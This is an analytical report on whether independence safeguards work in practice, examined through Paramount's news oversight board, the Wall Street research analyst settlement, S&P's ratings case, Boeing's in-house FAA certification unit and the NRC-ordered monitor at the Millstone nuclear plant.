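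Twelve state attorneys general tried another arrangement in September 2026, when they settled their antitrust objections to the Warner deal. Paramount agreed to create a five-member board to protect CBS News and CNN from influence by its owners and shareholders, a purpose closer to that of the NBC ombudsman. TheWrap's *Can Paramount’s CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?* sets out the terms. Members must be journalists with at least ten years' experience, and they serve three-year terms. Paramount can remove them only for good cause, but its directors appoint all five, and the board reports to those directors through the company's chief compliance officer.

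William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, had wanted Paramount to sell both news organisations. "This is ultimately not what I wanted," he said, adding that a week earlier the company had been unwilling to do anything (Los Angeles Times, *An editorial board will oversee CNN and CBS News*, 2026).

California's attorney general says the states can enforce the settlement in court, Bryant reported. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* argues that the board is too weak and that government enforcement would endanger press freedom. The second objection applies much more to some terms than to others. A judge need not review news coverage to decide whether Paramount appointed qualified journalists or dismissed one without good cause. But deciding whether an edit to a story served the owner would require the judge to review the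 journalism at the state's request.

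## Separating research from sales at investment banks and rating agencies

A newspaper story is hard to score for independence, but a bank's share analyst is easier to check because she rates each company she covers as a buy, a hold or a sell, and outsiders can compare her ratings with those of other analysts. Share research is therefore one of the few insulated functions whose independence in practice researchers have measured before and after regulators intervened.

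Research analysts work for banks that also earn fees from companies for selling their new shares and bonds and advising on mergers. Investors want an honest rating, but the company wants a high one and can take its next share sale to another bank if it doesn't get it. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), regulators alleged that during the technology boom bankers evaluated analysts' performance, which affected the analysts' pay, and influenced which companies they covered. Bankers also implicitly promised favourable research to companies whose business they wanted, and analysts joined in the sales presentations.

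Brad Barber and colleagues found, in a study that GAO reviewed, that analysts at one point in the boom issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell. Economists disagree about how much this hurt investors. One study found signs that biased recommendations had moved wealth from individual investors to institutions. But the economist Erik Sirri argued that regulators never clearly connected the conflicts to investors' losses. Some evidence also suggests that market prices already allowed for the bias.

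### The terms of the 2003 settlement

In April 2003 ten large firms, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and with state and industry regulators. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists $875 million in penalties and repaid profits, $432.5 million for independent research for the firms' customers, and $80 million for investor education. Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which in three cases included publishing fraudulent research. Two more firms, Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners, settled on much the same terms in 2004.

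The arrangement became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. Its working rules are in *Addendum A*, which formed part of a court judgment against each firm:

- Reporting lines: the research department could not report to or through investment banking. The two heads could share a boss only if that person had no direct responsibility for banking.
- Budget: senior management set it without input from the bankers and without regard to banking revenue. The audit committee of the parent company's board reviewed the process every year.
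- Pay: bankers had no say. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of the quality and accuracy of her research, and managers had to write down the basis for each decision.
- Coverage: bankers had no say in whether analysts started or stopped covering a particular company.
- Contact: bankers could ask analysts about a possible deal only through research management or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. The few exceptions included large conferences and conversations unrelated to business.

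Inspectors could enforce these rules without deciding whether a rating was honest. They could ask for the written basis of an analyst's bonus, or find out who had attended a meeting. The firms also had to publish their analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter, which outsiders could use to run their own tests.

The pay rule had a large gap, because an analyst's pay could still depend on the whole firm's revenue. State regulators, investors and academics told GAO that analysts still knew a negative rating could lose the bank business and reduce their own pay. A consumer group said that only a ban on doing both research and investment banking would remove the conflict.

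### One visit from the monitor

Each firm had to hire and pay an independent monitor acceptable to the regulators. Under *Addendum A*, the firm could not dismiss the monitor without written approval from the SEC's staff, and the monitor could not do other work for the firm during the job or for three years afterward. The firm had to adopt the monitor's recommendations or propose alternatives, and if the firm and the monitor could not agree, the SEC's staff decided. These terms address much of the concern about a monitor who depends on the firm for fees.

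But the monitor made only one review. It started 18 months after the judgment, and the report was due within 24 months of the judgment. The report went to regulators but not to the public. Five years after the judgment, the firm itself certified that it had complied.

GAO read the monitors' reports and found that all of them judged the firms' policies generally effective but recommended improvements. The monitors had checked documents, inspected the separation of the offices and interviewed staff. Their findings are good evidence that the firms made the changes they promised, but weaker evidence about the ratings, since an analyst and a banker could still talk outside the office. Two monitors acknowledged such limits but suggested that separate offices reinforced the message that analysts and bankers were not supposed to talk.

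Between 2005 and 2010, examiners from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulator, and its predecessors checked compliance with the settlement in 36 examinations and found deficiencies in eight. Five involved disclosures, such as a missing page number. In a more serious case, which examiners learned about from the firm itself, an electronic firewall had failed to block messages between analysts and bankers for nearly nine months. When GAO reported in January 2012, none of the eight cases had been referred for formal discipline, although the firewall case was still under review.

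### Banks that settled and banks that did not

Analysts became less generous, and by June 2003 the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had fallen to 3 to 1. But the fall began in mid-2000, when technology shares were collapsing, almost three years before the settlement. In 2002, two industry regulators also introduced rules on analysts' conflicts, which applied to firms that never signed the settlement as well. A simple comparison of ratings before and after 2003 therefore can't separate the settlement's effect from those of the market collapse and the 2002 rules.

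Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, compared recommendations from 1998 to 2009 at the 12 banks that settled, which they call sanctioned, with those at banks that did not.

According to a summary by Larocque (2017), the researchers measured bias as the difference between an analyst's rating and the median rating from all analysts covering the same share. If most analysts say hold and one says buy, that analyst is one step above the median. This adjusts for the quality of the company, because a good company should get high ratings from everyone. The researchers counted an analyst as affiliated if her employer had sold shares or bonds for the company or advised it on a merger. Most earlier studies covered only share sales, so they would have treated some analysts with a conflict as neutral.

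Affiliation bias is then the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts:

bias = average relative rating from affiliated analysts − average relative rating from unaffiliated analysts

The researchers estimated this gap for each group of banks, before and after the settlement. Both groups showed strong bias before the settlement. Afterwards, the bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, kept shrinking, and was gone by the end of the period. Affiliated analysts at the other banks remained strongly biased, giving more positive and fewer negative recommendations than unaffiliated analysts.

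Both groups of banks faced the market crash, the new industry rules and the publicity about tainted research, so none of these can easily explain why only one group changed. Corwin and colleagues conclude that the industry rules were "largely ineffective" at large banks that had not settled.

The comparison is limited because regulators did not choose the 12 banks at random. Investigators had publicly exposed these prominent firms, which might have cleaned up their research to repair their reputations even without a firewall. Every sanctioned bank also faced all the settlement's measures at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of the fine, the pay rules and the monitor. The researchers think the settlement raised the expected cost of publishing biased research.

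Larocque reports that the bias remaining at sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while those hired later showed none. At the other banks, both groups were biased. Earlier and later hires at the sanctioned banks would both have had reason to fear another penalty, which suggests that fear of punishment was only part of the reason bias fell there. The researchers attribute the difference between the two groups to a change in culture, hiring or training.

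FINRA's enforcement record suggests the same, though GAO counted only ten cases about conflicts between research and banking from 2005 to 2010. The five against settling firms were largely about disclosure. Three of the five against other firms were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay.

### Weaker effects and possible costs

Other comparisons suggest the settlement was less effective. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst Recommendations?* (2017) compared affiliated analysts in the United States with those in other countries around the time of mergers. Their optimism fell significantly more in the United States over the 180 days surrounding a deal's announcement, but the evidence was mixed for the 90 days before it. Ohad Kadan and colleagues, whose work GAO also reviewed, found that the bias in buy recommendations largely disappeared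 after the reforms, but that affiliated analysts were still less likely than others to recommend holding or selling.

Independent research can also be less accurate or less informative. Yuyan Guan and colleagues found that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts after the reforms. GAO reviewed four studies of whether investors learned more from recommendations after the reforms, and three found that they learned the same amount or less. Analysts may have lost useful information when they stopped talking freely to bankers, but too many other changes coincided with the reforms to be sure. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, published about twenty years after the settlement, which found that recommendations had improved for institutional investors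 but not for ordinary investors.

Still, research did not improve when Congress allowed closer contact. The 2012 JOBS Act relaxed the limits on analysts' involvement when smaller companies first sell shares to the public. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) found that analysts involved in these sales were more optimistic and less accurate. Investors who bought after such an analyst's first report lost over 3% by the company's next earnings release, while the companies, analysts and banks appeared to benefit.

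### Why none of the terms remain in force

*Addendum A* to the settlement says that after five years the SEC would be expected to agree to change any remaining term on separation or disclosure, unless it thought the change was against the public interest. The duty to supply independent research ended for most firms in July 2009. In 2010, at the firms' request, a court removed terms that mostly duplicated industry rules. But the judge, William Pauley, refused to let analysts and bankers talk without a chaperone, a change that both the SEC and the banks wanted.

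In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts across the industry. The banks bound by the settlement then argued that they had to follow two sets of rules while their competitors followed one. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), they complained that a banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining terms, citing the expiry clause and Rule 2241 in its court filing (SEC, 2025). The court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On*, an article by Cook, FINRA's chief executive. So none of the settlement's special rules is in force in 2026.

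Much of the separation survives in Rule 2241. Bankers may not supervise analysts, review their draft reports or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. Unlike the settlement, the industry rules have also long prohibited retaliation against an analyst for unfavourable research on a client. The main loss is the general ban on contact between bankers and analysts without a chaperone. Firms must now have barriers "reasonably designed" to insulate analysts, and can decide when a chaperone is needed.

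Uyeda (2025), an SEC commissioner, defended the decision in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* and blamed costly requirements for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies. Cook also supports the decision but attributes the decline to several factors. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the Wall Street Journal that analysts might become corrupt again. Cook replied that the settlement had not prevented misconduct, since in 2014 analysts at several settling firms had improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares. Cook added that regulators had never brought a case under the settlement's terms.

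The 2014 episode shows that the wall could fail. The absence of cases is weaker evidence, because the bias at sanctioned banks disappeared during years when regulators brought no cases. Rule 2241 also replaced one of the industry rules that Corwin and colleagues found largely ineffective, which is awkward for the SEC's position. Their data end in 2009, so they cannot show whether the newer rule works better. Researchers could repeat the test on ratings issued since the settlement ended, but the rules may change again first. FINRA's agenda for October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" its research rules, and it is still gathering views on the plan.

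### Standard & Poor's and the puffery defence

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the organisation selling the bonds usually pays for the grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest agencies, told investors that its ratings were independent and objective. In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for about $5 billion over its ratings of mortgage-backed investments in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The government alleged that S&P had weakened its rating models and delayed updating them to avoid losing business from the banks that sold these investments.

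The Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for frauds affecting federally insured banks. It argued that S&P's own public promise of independence was a fraud, rather than that S&P had broken a settlement or a merger condition.

S&P replied that its statements were puffery, which a court cannot treat as fraud. In American law, puffery is a boast so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. The argument had worked in December 2012, when a federal appeals court in New York ruled against shareholders of S&P's parent company, McGraw-Hill, who had complained about its statements on S&P's integrity and credibility.

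This defence is awkward for a rating agency, because investors have little use for a rating they do not believe is independent. When Judge David Carter, a federal judge in central California, refused to dismiss the case in July 2013, he asked whether S&P was saying that its ratings added nothing of value if nobody believed in its objectivity. He also found that S&P had gone beyond general boasts and described policies that it said were in operation. Its code of conduct, for example, barred it from holding back a rating change because of the possible effect on itself or on the issuer. A court can compare such a statement with what the company did.

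S&P settled the case before trial in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that it had promised that business relationships would not affect its ratings. It also acknowledged that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to one of its models had depended partly on how they would affect its relationships with issuers. Investors learned this years after they had bought the investments, and only because the government could demand internal documents.

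Carter's ruling is a limited guide to other cases. At that stage a judge assumes that the government's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. No jury decided whether S&P had knowingly deceived anyone, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. Only the government can enforce the 1989 law, so an investor could not have brought the same suit. A court applying one of the newer laws on false statements by AI companies would have to start from that law's wording.

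Other judges may still accept Carter's reasoning that a company makes a claim of fact when it describes a specific safeguard as already working. The New York decision suggests that a company faces much less legal risk if it only praises its own integrity, so lawyers who read both have a reason to make future promises vaguer.

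## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees check their employer's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency responsible for aviation safety. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. At times they have also issued the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before Boeing can deliver it.

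Boeing employees certify aircraft for the FAA under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's commitment to their independence comes from federal rules, so it is firmer than a press statement. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (February 2024), members of Boeing's certification unit are legally distinct from Boeing while they do delegated work and must act independently of it.

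The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their own products well. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the current programme, which dates from 2005, the FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or critical ones for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

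### Who chooses the members and what the rules forbid

The unit's members are Boeing employees. In 2011 the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that the programme had "significantly reduced" the FAA's role in approving them. The unit is now part of Boeing's Chief Aerospace Safety Office, whose head reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.

Boeing must give the members enough authority to do their delegated work and must protect that work from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA also evaluates whether members have the time and standing to work "without pressure or influence from other parts of the organization", as quoted in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

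These rules did not keep the unit independent. By 2015 the FAA had found that employees who should have represented the agency were representing Boeing. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the unit's two most senior people would not advocate for the company. It paid $12 million to close this and other enforcement cases, and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought these sums insignificant for a company that made nearly $20 billion in gross profit in 2018.

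Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software that relied on a single sensor was central to both crashes. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, found several cases in which unit members had important safety information about the MAX but did not pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had tried to raise the issues inside Boeing.

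### Three surveys about pressure

Boeing and the FAA have both surveyed employees about pressure, and the public learned the results only through leaks and congressional investigations. A whistleblower gave the House committee a survey that Boeing had run in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported on an FAA letter about the agency's own survey in 2021. Boeing sent the FAA a summary of a third survey in 2024, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) made the summary public.

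| | November 2016 | May to July 2021 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Boeing | FAA | Boeing |
| Who answered | Over 520 members of the certification unit | Boeing engineers, number unclear | About 2,100 factory workers and managers |
| What the figure counts | Believed they had experienced "undue pressure" | Raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence | Answered favourably to "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards" |
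| Result | 39% | 35% | 47% |

The row does not show pressure easing slightly from 39% to 35% and then rising sharply to 53%, the share who did not agree with the statement in 2024. The 2024 survey covered people who build aircraft, most of whom have no delegated authority. It also asked about their teams' standards, whereas the 2016 survey asked unit members about their own experience. A unit member can feel heavy pressure and still refuse an approval, so she could truthfully report undue pressure in 2016 and agree with the 2024 statement. Some of the 53% may also have given a neutral answer, which surveys of this kind usually offer.

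Even the first two figures, both about certification work, are hard to compare. An engineer may be more guarded with her employer than with the regulator, or less guarded if she fears the regulator will pass on what she said. Levin also noted that it was unclear how well the FAA's interviewees represented the whole unit.

Each survey is still informative on its own. In 2016, four-fifths of those who reported undue pressure had experienced it more than once, and in their comments they blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles. One engineer told the FAA in 2021 that colleagues in design "don't listen and keep pushing". The 2024 survey took place while the FAA was limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, well below the 52 a month that Boeing had built in 2018. Even then, Boeing itself concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant". None of the three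 surveys measured how often employees gave in to pressure and approved something they should have refused.

The 2016 result became public at a House hearing in October 2019, after both crashes. Asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But employees can understand the reporting procedure without trusting it. The chief engineer gave a better answer, saying that Boeing trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it.

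Somebody would have to ask the whole unit the same questions every year to find out whether pressure is falling. The expert panel recommended surveying safety culture regularly and having outside organisations assess it.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required the FAA to eliminate or minimise interference with unit members and also required the expert review. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme for unit members with concerns about their work.

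The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and had unusually good access. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. It held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour with Boeing and FAA employees.

The panel's review had limits. Boeing marked the documents as proprietary, and the panel's members had signed agreements that kept such material out of their report, so readers cannot check the findings against the evidence. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also included the manager of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, because the law reserved a seat for someone with such experience. He knew the subject well, but the panel was also judging the FAA's oversight.

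The panel found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation and had effectively shown employees that the unit was independent. But Boeing could still punish a member of the unit through her salary or her place in the furlough ranking, which helps decide who goes on leave when work is short. Some members said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for. Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove because managers reassign engineers for many ordinary reasons.

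Boeing had not put all of the new structure into practice. Several engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old organisation. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. An outsider who saw only the new organisation chart would have thought the unit considerably more independent than it was.

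The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its changes were working, received none, and concluded that the company was not actively monitoring their effect. Boeing's complaint system would not have supplied the missing evidence. Employees doubted that the reporting portal was really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved the concerns they heard. A manager who decided on pay and discipline might also have to investigate a report from her own department.

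Some of the pressure came from the FAA itself. FAA employees described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled both the unit member and the agency's oversight team without consulting either. The managers may have been right on the technical questions, but a member who refuses an approval relies on the regulator's support. She has less reason to refuse next time if FAA managers have settled the matter with her employer. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding such disputes.

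### Complaints that waited more than a year

In September 2022, to implement the 2020 law, the FAA required companies with certification units to report allegations of interference. Boeing investigates each allegation and sends its conclusion to the FAA, which accepts or rejects it. Boeing therefore judges complaints about itself first, and the FAA's review is the main protection against a self-serving conclusion.

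The FAA was slow to review allegations of undue pressure. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported on 34 that Boeing had passed to the agency. Fifteen had been unresolved for more than a year, two of them for more than two years. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. Its own rules had at first allowed 30 days for a review, and later 75.

Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Boeing's first draft of its new reporting procedures did not require the details the FAA needed to judge an investigation, and the FAA took more than two months to object. After publishing an approved version in June 2023, Boeing began notifying the FAA of allegations within seven days, down from almost six months, but it kept leaving out necessary details, so FAA staff had to request them in writing and wait. In September 2023 the FAA added another layer of review to make its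 decisions more consistent, which lengthened the process again.

For a unit member, a year's delay may matter as much as the decision. She still works at Boeing, where a manager she has accused may still influence her pay, and her colleagues can see that her complaint has brought no result. In the 2016 survey, roughly 200 people reported undue pressure, but the inspector general examined only 34 allegations. The two counts cover different periods, and pressure may have fallen in between, but the slow process may also have discouraged people from using it.

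### Boeing regains its authority

The FAA's strongest sanction is to take back delegated work. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. It cited the crashes and poor production quality, not interference with unit members.

The FAA still relieved some of the pressure by taking back the final inspections. FAA managers told the inspector general that members were most likely to face undue pressure at this stage, because Boeing could deliver the aircraft once it had the certificate. Before the FAA took over, Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which could leave a member too little time to inspect it properly. When FAA inspectors took over, the agency made Boeing schedule inspections in advance.

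In August 2023 FAA officials asked to give the certificates back to Boeing. The managers who supported the request did not know that another part of the same FAA branch had open investigations into undue pressure. The official who drafted the request said that aircraft quality had steadily improved. The inspector general tested that claim with a regression on the FAA's own 737 inspections from December 2020 to July 2023 and found that the average number of issues per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the period. Stricter inspectors could also have caused the rise, but the data did not support a claim of steady improvement.

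The inspector general then asked what criteria Boeing had to meet. The FAA said criteria existed but could not produce them. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

The managers had one good argument for returning the work. They said nobody could tell whether Boeing's changes to protect unit members worked until Boeing's employees did final inspections again. The FAA later tried this gradually. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025, though the news site ArcaMax reported that this covered tasks other than airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025).

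Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors certified aircraft in different weeks, so comparing their findings resembles an outcome test. If pressure made Boeing's employees lenient, they should have recorded fewer problems than the inspectors did. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that eight months of findings had been "comparable", and from 20 July it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

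The result is encouraging, and it is better evidence than the reorganisation alone. But the FAA's announcement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how close the findings were or how many aircraft the comparison covered. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of inspections, and had a strong reason not to interfere with its inspectors while its authority depended on the result. The announcement does not mention the allegations of undue pressure.

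That reason is weaker now that Boeing has its authority back and the FAA no longer inspects in alternate weeks. Commercial pressure may also be growing, since the FAA had raised its monthly limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA can reply that its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production. The Alaska Airlines panel had left Boeing's factory without bolts that should have held it in place, and an inspector on the assembly line would have had a better chance of noticing this than one checking the finished aircraft. The FAA could do this and still carry out the final inspections itself in a few randomly chosen weeks each year, which would continue the comparison.

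## The Millstone nuclear plant and the monitor ordered by its regulator

In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the owner of the Millstone nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, that none of its three reactors could restart until it had a plan to protect employees who raise safety concerns and an outside monitor to oversee the plan. The FAA, by contrast, did not cite pressure on the people who certify aircraft when it took work back from Boeing.

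The owner, Northeast Utilities, shut Millstone's three reactors between November 1995 and March 1996, one for refuelling and two because of problems with safety equipment. In June 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put Millstone in a category of plants that could restart only with its commissioners' permission.

### A plant that punished people for speaking up

The company had known about the problem for years. In 1991 an internal task group blamed it on a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In January 1996 another internal review found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC had already issued three fines for discrimination at Millstone between 1993 and 1996. In one case the NRC (1993) proposed a fine of $100,000, partly because the company had harassed a supervisor, Paul Blanch, after he raised a potentially significant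 safety issue.

In September 1996 an NRC team that had reviewed ten years of cases concluded that the plant "did not tolerate dissenting views", according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). Employees had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which the team read as a sign that the company's own channels did not work. Employees also believed that managers who discriminated went undisciplined. Large numbers of faults were being found at all three reactors, which suggested to the agency that some employees had kept quiet about problems they knew of. Outsiders can seldom compare the faults in a plant with those its staff reported, as the agency could here.

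### What the order required

The order of 24 October 1996 gave the company 30 days to propose a monitor and 60 days to write a plan and begin carrying it out. The NRC had to approve both the monitor and its methods. The order barred from the monitor's team anyone who had worked directly on the activities it would oversee, and it allowed the team to go anywhere on the site. At least once a quarter, the team had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not request changes before the NRC saw a report. The company had to answer every recommendation.

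An employee might also bring a safety concern to the monitor, which would first encourage her to take it to the company, and then to the NRC. If she refused both, the monitor would pass the concern to the NRC.

The monitors in the Wall Street settlement made a single review, but the oversight at Millstone would continue until the company showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

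### Little Harbor's interviews and ratings

The company proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper to the commissioners from the head of the NRC's staff, describes the firm's selection and methods. NRC staff interviewed each member of the team by telephone. In April 1997 they approved the firm on condition that both it and the company certify its financial independence, meaning that it had no financial tie to the company other than being paid for the monitoring. The NRC approved the oversight plan in July and gave the firm final approval in August.

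Little Harbor relied heavily on structured interviews. It spoke to 239 workers in June and July 1997 and to 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group and department. It asked whether they were willing to raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them properly. Two rounds allowed a comparison over time, which the surveys at Boeing could not provide. But the company had begun to carry out its plan in February 1997, so the comparison would have missed any improvement before June.

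The firm combined the interviews with its own investigations and reviews of company programmes to rate Millstone on twelve attributes of a strong safety culture. Ratings ran from red, for a significant weakness, through three grades of yellow to green, for world class. Red and the lowest yellow were unacceptable for a restart. Little Harbor then grouped the twelve ratings under four criteria:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
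- Management evaluates and resolves them effectively.
- The employee concerns programme, a separate office that investigates complaints, deals with those that management has not resolved.
- Managers find and repair the parts of the plant where the climate for raising concerns is poor.

The company wrote these criteria itself, which is a weakness, though Little Harbor wrote the twelve attributes. Little Harbor presented its findings at public meetings near the plant. Some were harsh. In July 1997, for example, it reported that the concerns programme was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. The company enlarged the programme from three or four full-time staff before the order to about 25 by April 1998.

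By March 1998 Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations, and the company had answered all but the four newest. Little Harbor fully accepted 43 of the answers, accepted another 24 but wanted to watch the results, and had not yet evaluated the other 40. In April it nevertheless judged the company's performance acceptable for restart on all four criteria.

The NRC also checked the monitor's work. Around the turn of 1998, an agency team found that Little Harbor had not yet examined several of the company's activities and was not formally tracking the company's answers. In its first quarterly report, Little Harbor had simply referred readers to its old slides. It then filled these gaps. The team also read 18 files from the concerns programme and found the investigations unbiased and their conclusions properly supported.

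The NRC, though, depended on Little Harbor for the views of the workforce. In January 1999 its chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked her staff whether they had questioned employees independently. They had spoken to some, but too few to draw a statistical conclusion, according to the transcript, *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999).

### Reading the complaint numbers

Callan also reported how many complaints the company and the NRC had received, and how many each had substantiated by April 1998.

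| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Substantiated | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated | 14 (21 still open) | 10 (24 still open) |

The 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any US nuclear site. NRC staff did not take this as a sign of failure, because the company was urging employees to speak up and was hearing far more concerns than the agency was. Research on whistleblowing hotlines supports that reading, as does the share of concerns that the company substantiated, which stayed at about 55% while the number of concerns doubled. If the campaign had mainly produced trivial complaints, that share should have fallen. However, the company's own investigators decided which concerns counted as substantiated.

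In the second half of 1998, allegations to the NRC fell to fewer than one a month, which the staff saw as progress. John Markowicz, vice chairman of Connecticut's nuclear advisory council, warned the commissioners that employees might now be reluctant to go to the NRC, because the agency's inspector general had just criticised its handling of harassment complaints at Millstone. Most of the fall came before that criticism, so it probably had another cause. But Markowicz was right that the count alone could not show whether employees trusted the company more or the regulator less.

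The order may also have given workers a reason to seem content, because their jobs depended on a restart, which depended partly on what they told Little Harbor. Their answers could still be true, but this incentive is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on interviews.

### Two dismissals while the monitor was on site

In August 1997, the company dismissed two contract engineers who had questioned a manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1999), their supervisor accused one of insubordination and the other of missing deadlines, but he had recorded no problem with either man's work until two days before he recommended dismissing them. Investigators also found evidence that he and his manager felt pressure to finish the manual on schedule and saw the engineers as "roadblocks". The company's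 contracts and legal departments let the dismissals go ahead without asking for proof of poor performance.

The employee concerns programme and Little Harbor investigated separately, and both found retaliation. The company reported this to the NRC in September, reversed the dismissals and offered the engineers their jobs back. It also created a board of managers to review any proposed discipline more severe than a verbal warning.

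So the order had not stopped managers from retaliating, even ten months after the NRC issued it. But two groups paid by the company discovered the retaliation within weeks and reported it, although their finding exposed the company to a fine. This is better evidence of Little Harbor's independence than the certificate it signed. The NRC took until 9 March 1999 to propose an $88,000 penalty.

### Permission to operate as leverage

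The commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998, and it started up in July, more than two years after it had shut down. In December 1997 the NRC had proposed a fine of $2.1 million for other violations at Millstone. *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, in Modern Power Systems, described it as the agency's largest. The fine was probably small compared with the cost of the shutdown, because an idle reactor earns nothing and its owner still has to pay the staff.

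Fines had not changed how Millstone's managers treated employees, but the company changed a great deal once it needed permission to operate. The order does not explain all of the change, because new managers had arrived in late 1996 and the company also had to satisfy a separate order about the plant's design. The regulator's leverage would also be hard to repeat, since the reactors were already shut down for technical reasons. A regulator would hesitate much longer before closing a working plant over its employees' fear of speaking up.

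A regulator also loses much of its leverage over a company once it grants permission to operate. The NRC therefore kept Little Harbor in place after the restart to see whether the improvement would last.

### Dropping the ban on future work

Little Harbor's contract barred it from working at any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to write flattering reports to win more business. In December 1998 Northeast Utilities said it wanted to hire Little Harbor for periodic reviews once the order ended, which meant dropping the clause. NRC staff did not object. According to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999), they believed Little Harbor had been suitably independent and critical for 20 months. Little Harbor had also won the trust of local people, several of whom wanted it to stay.

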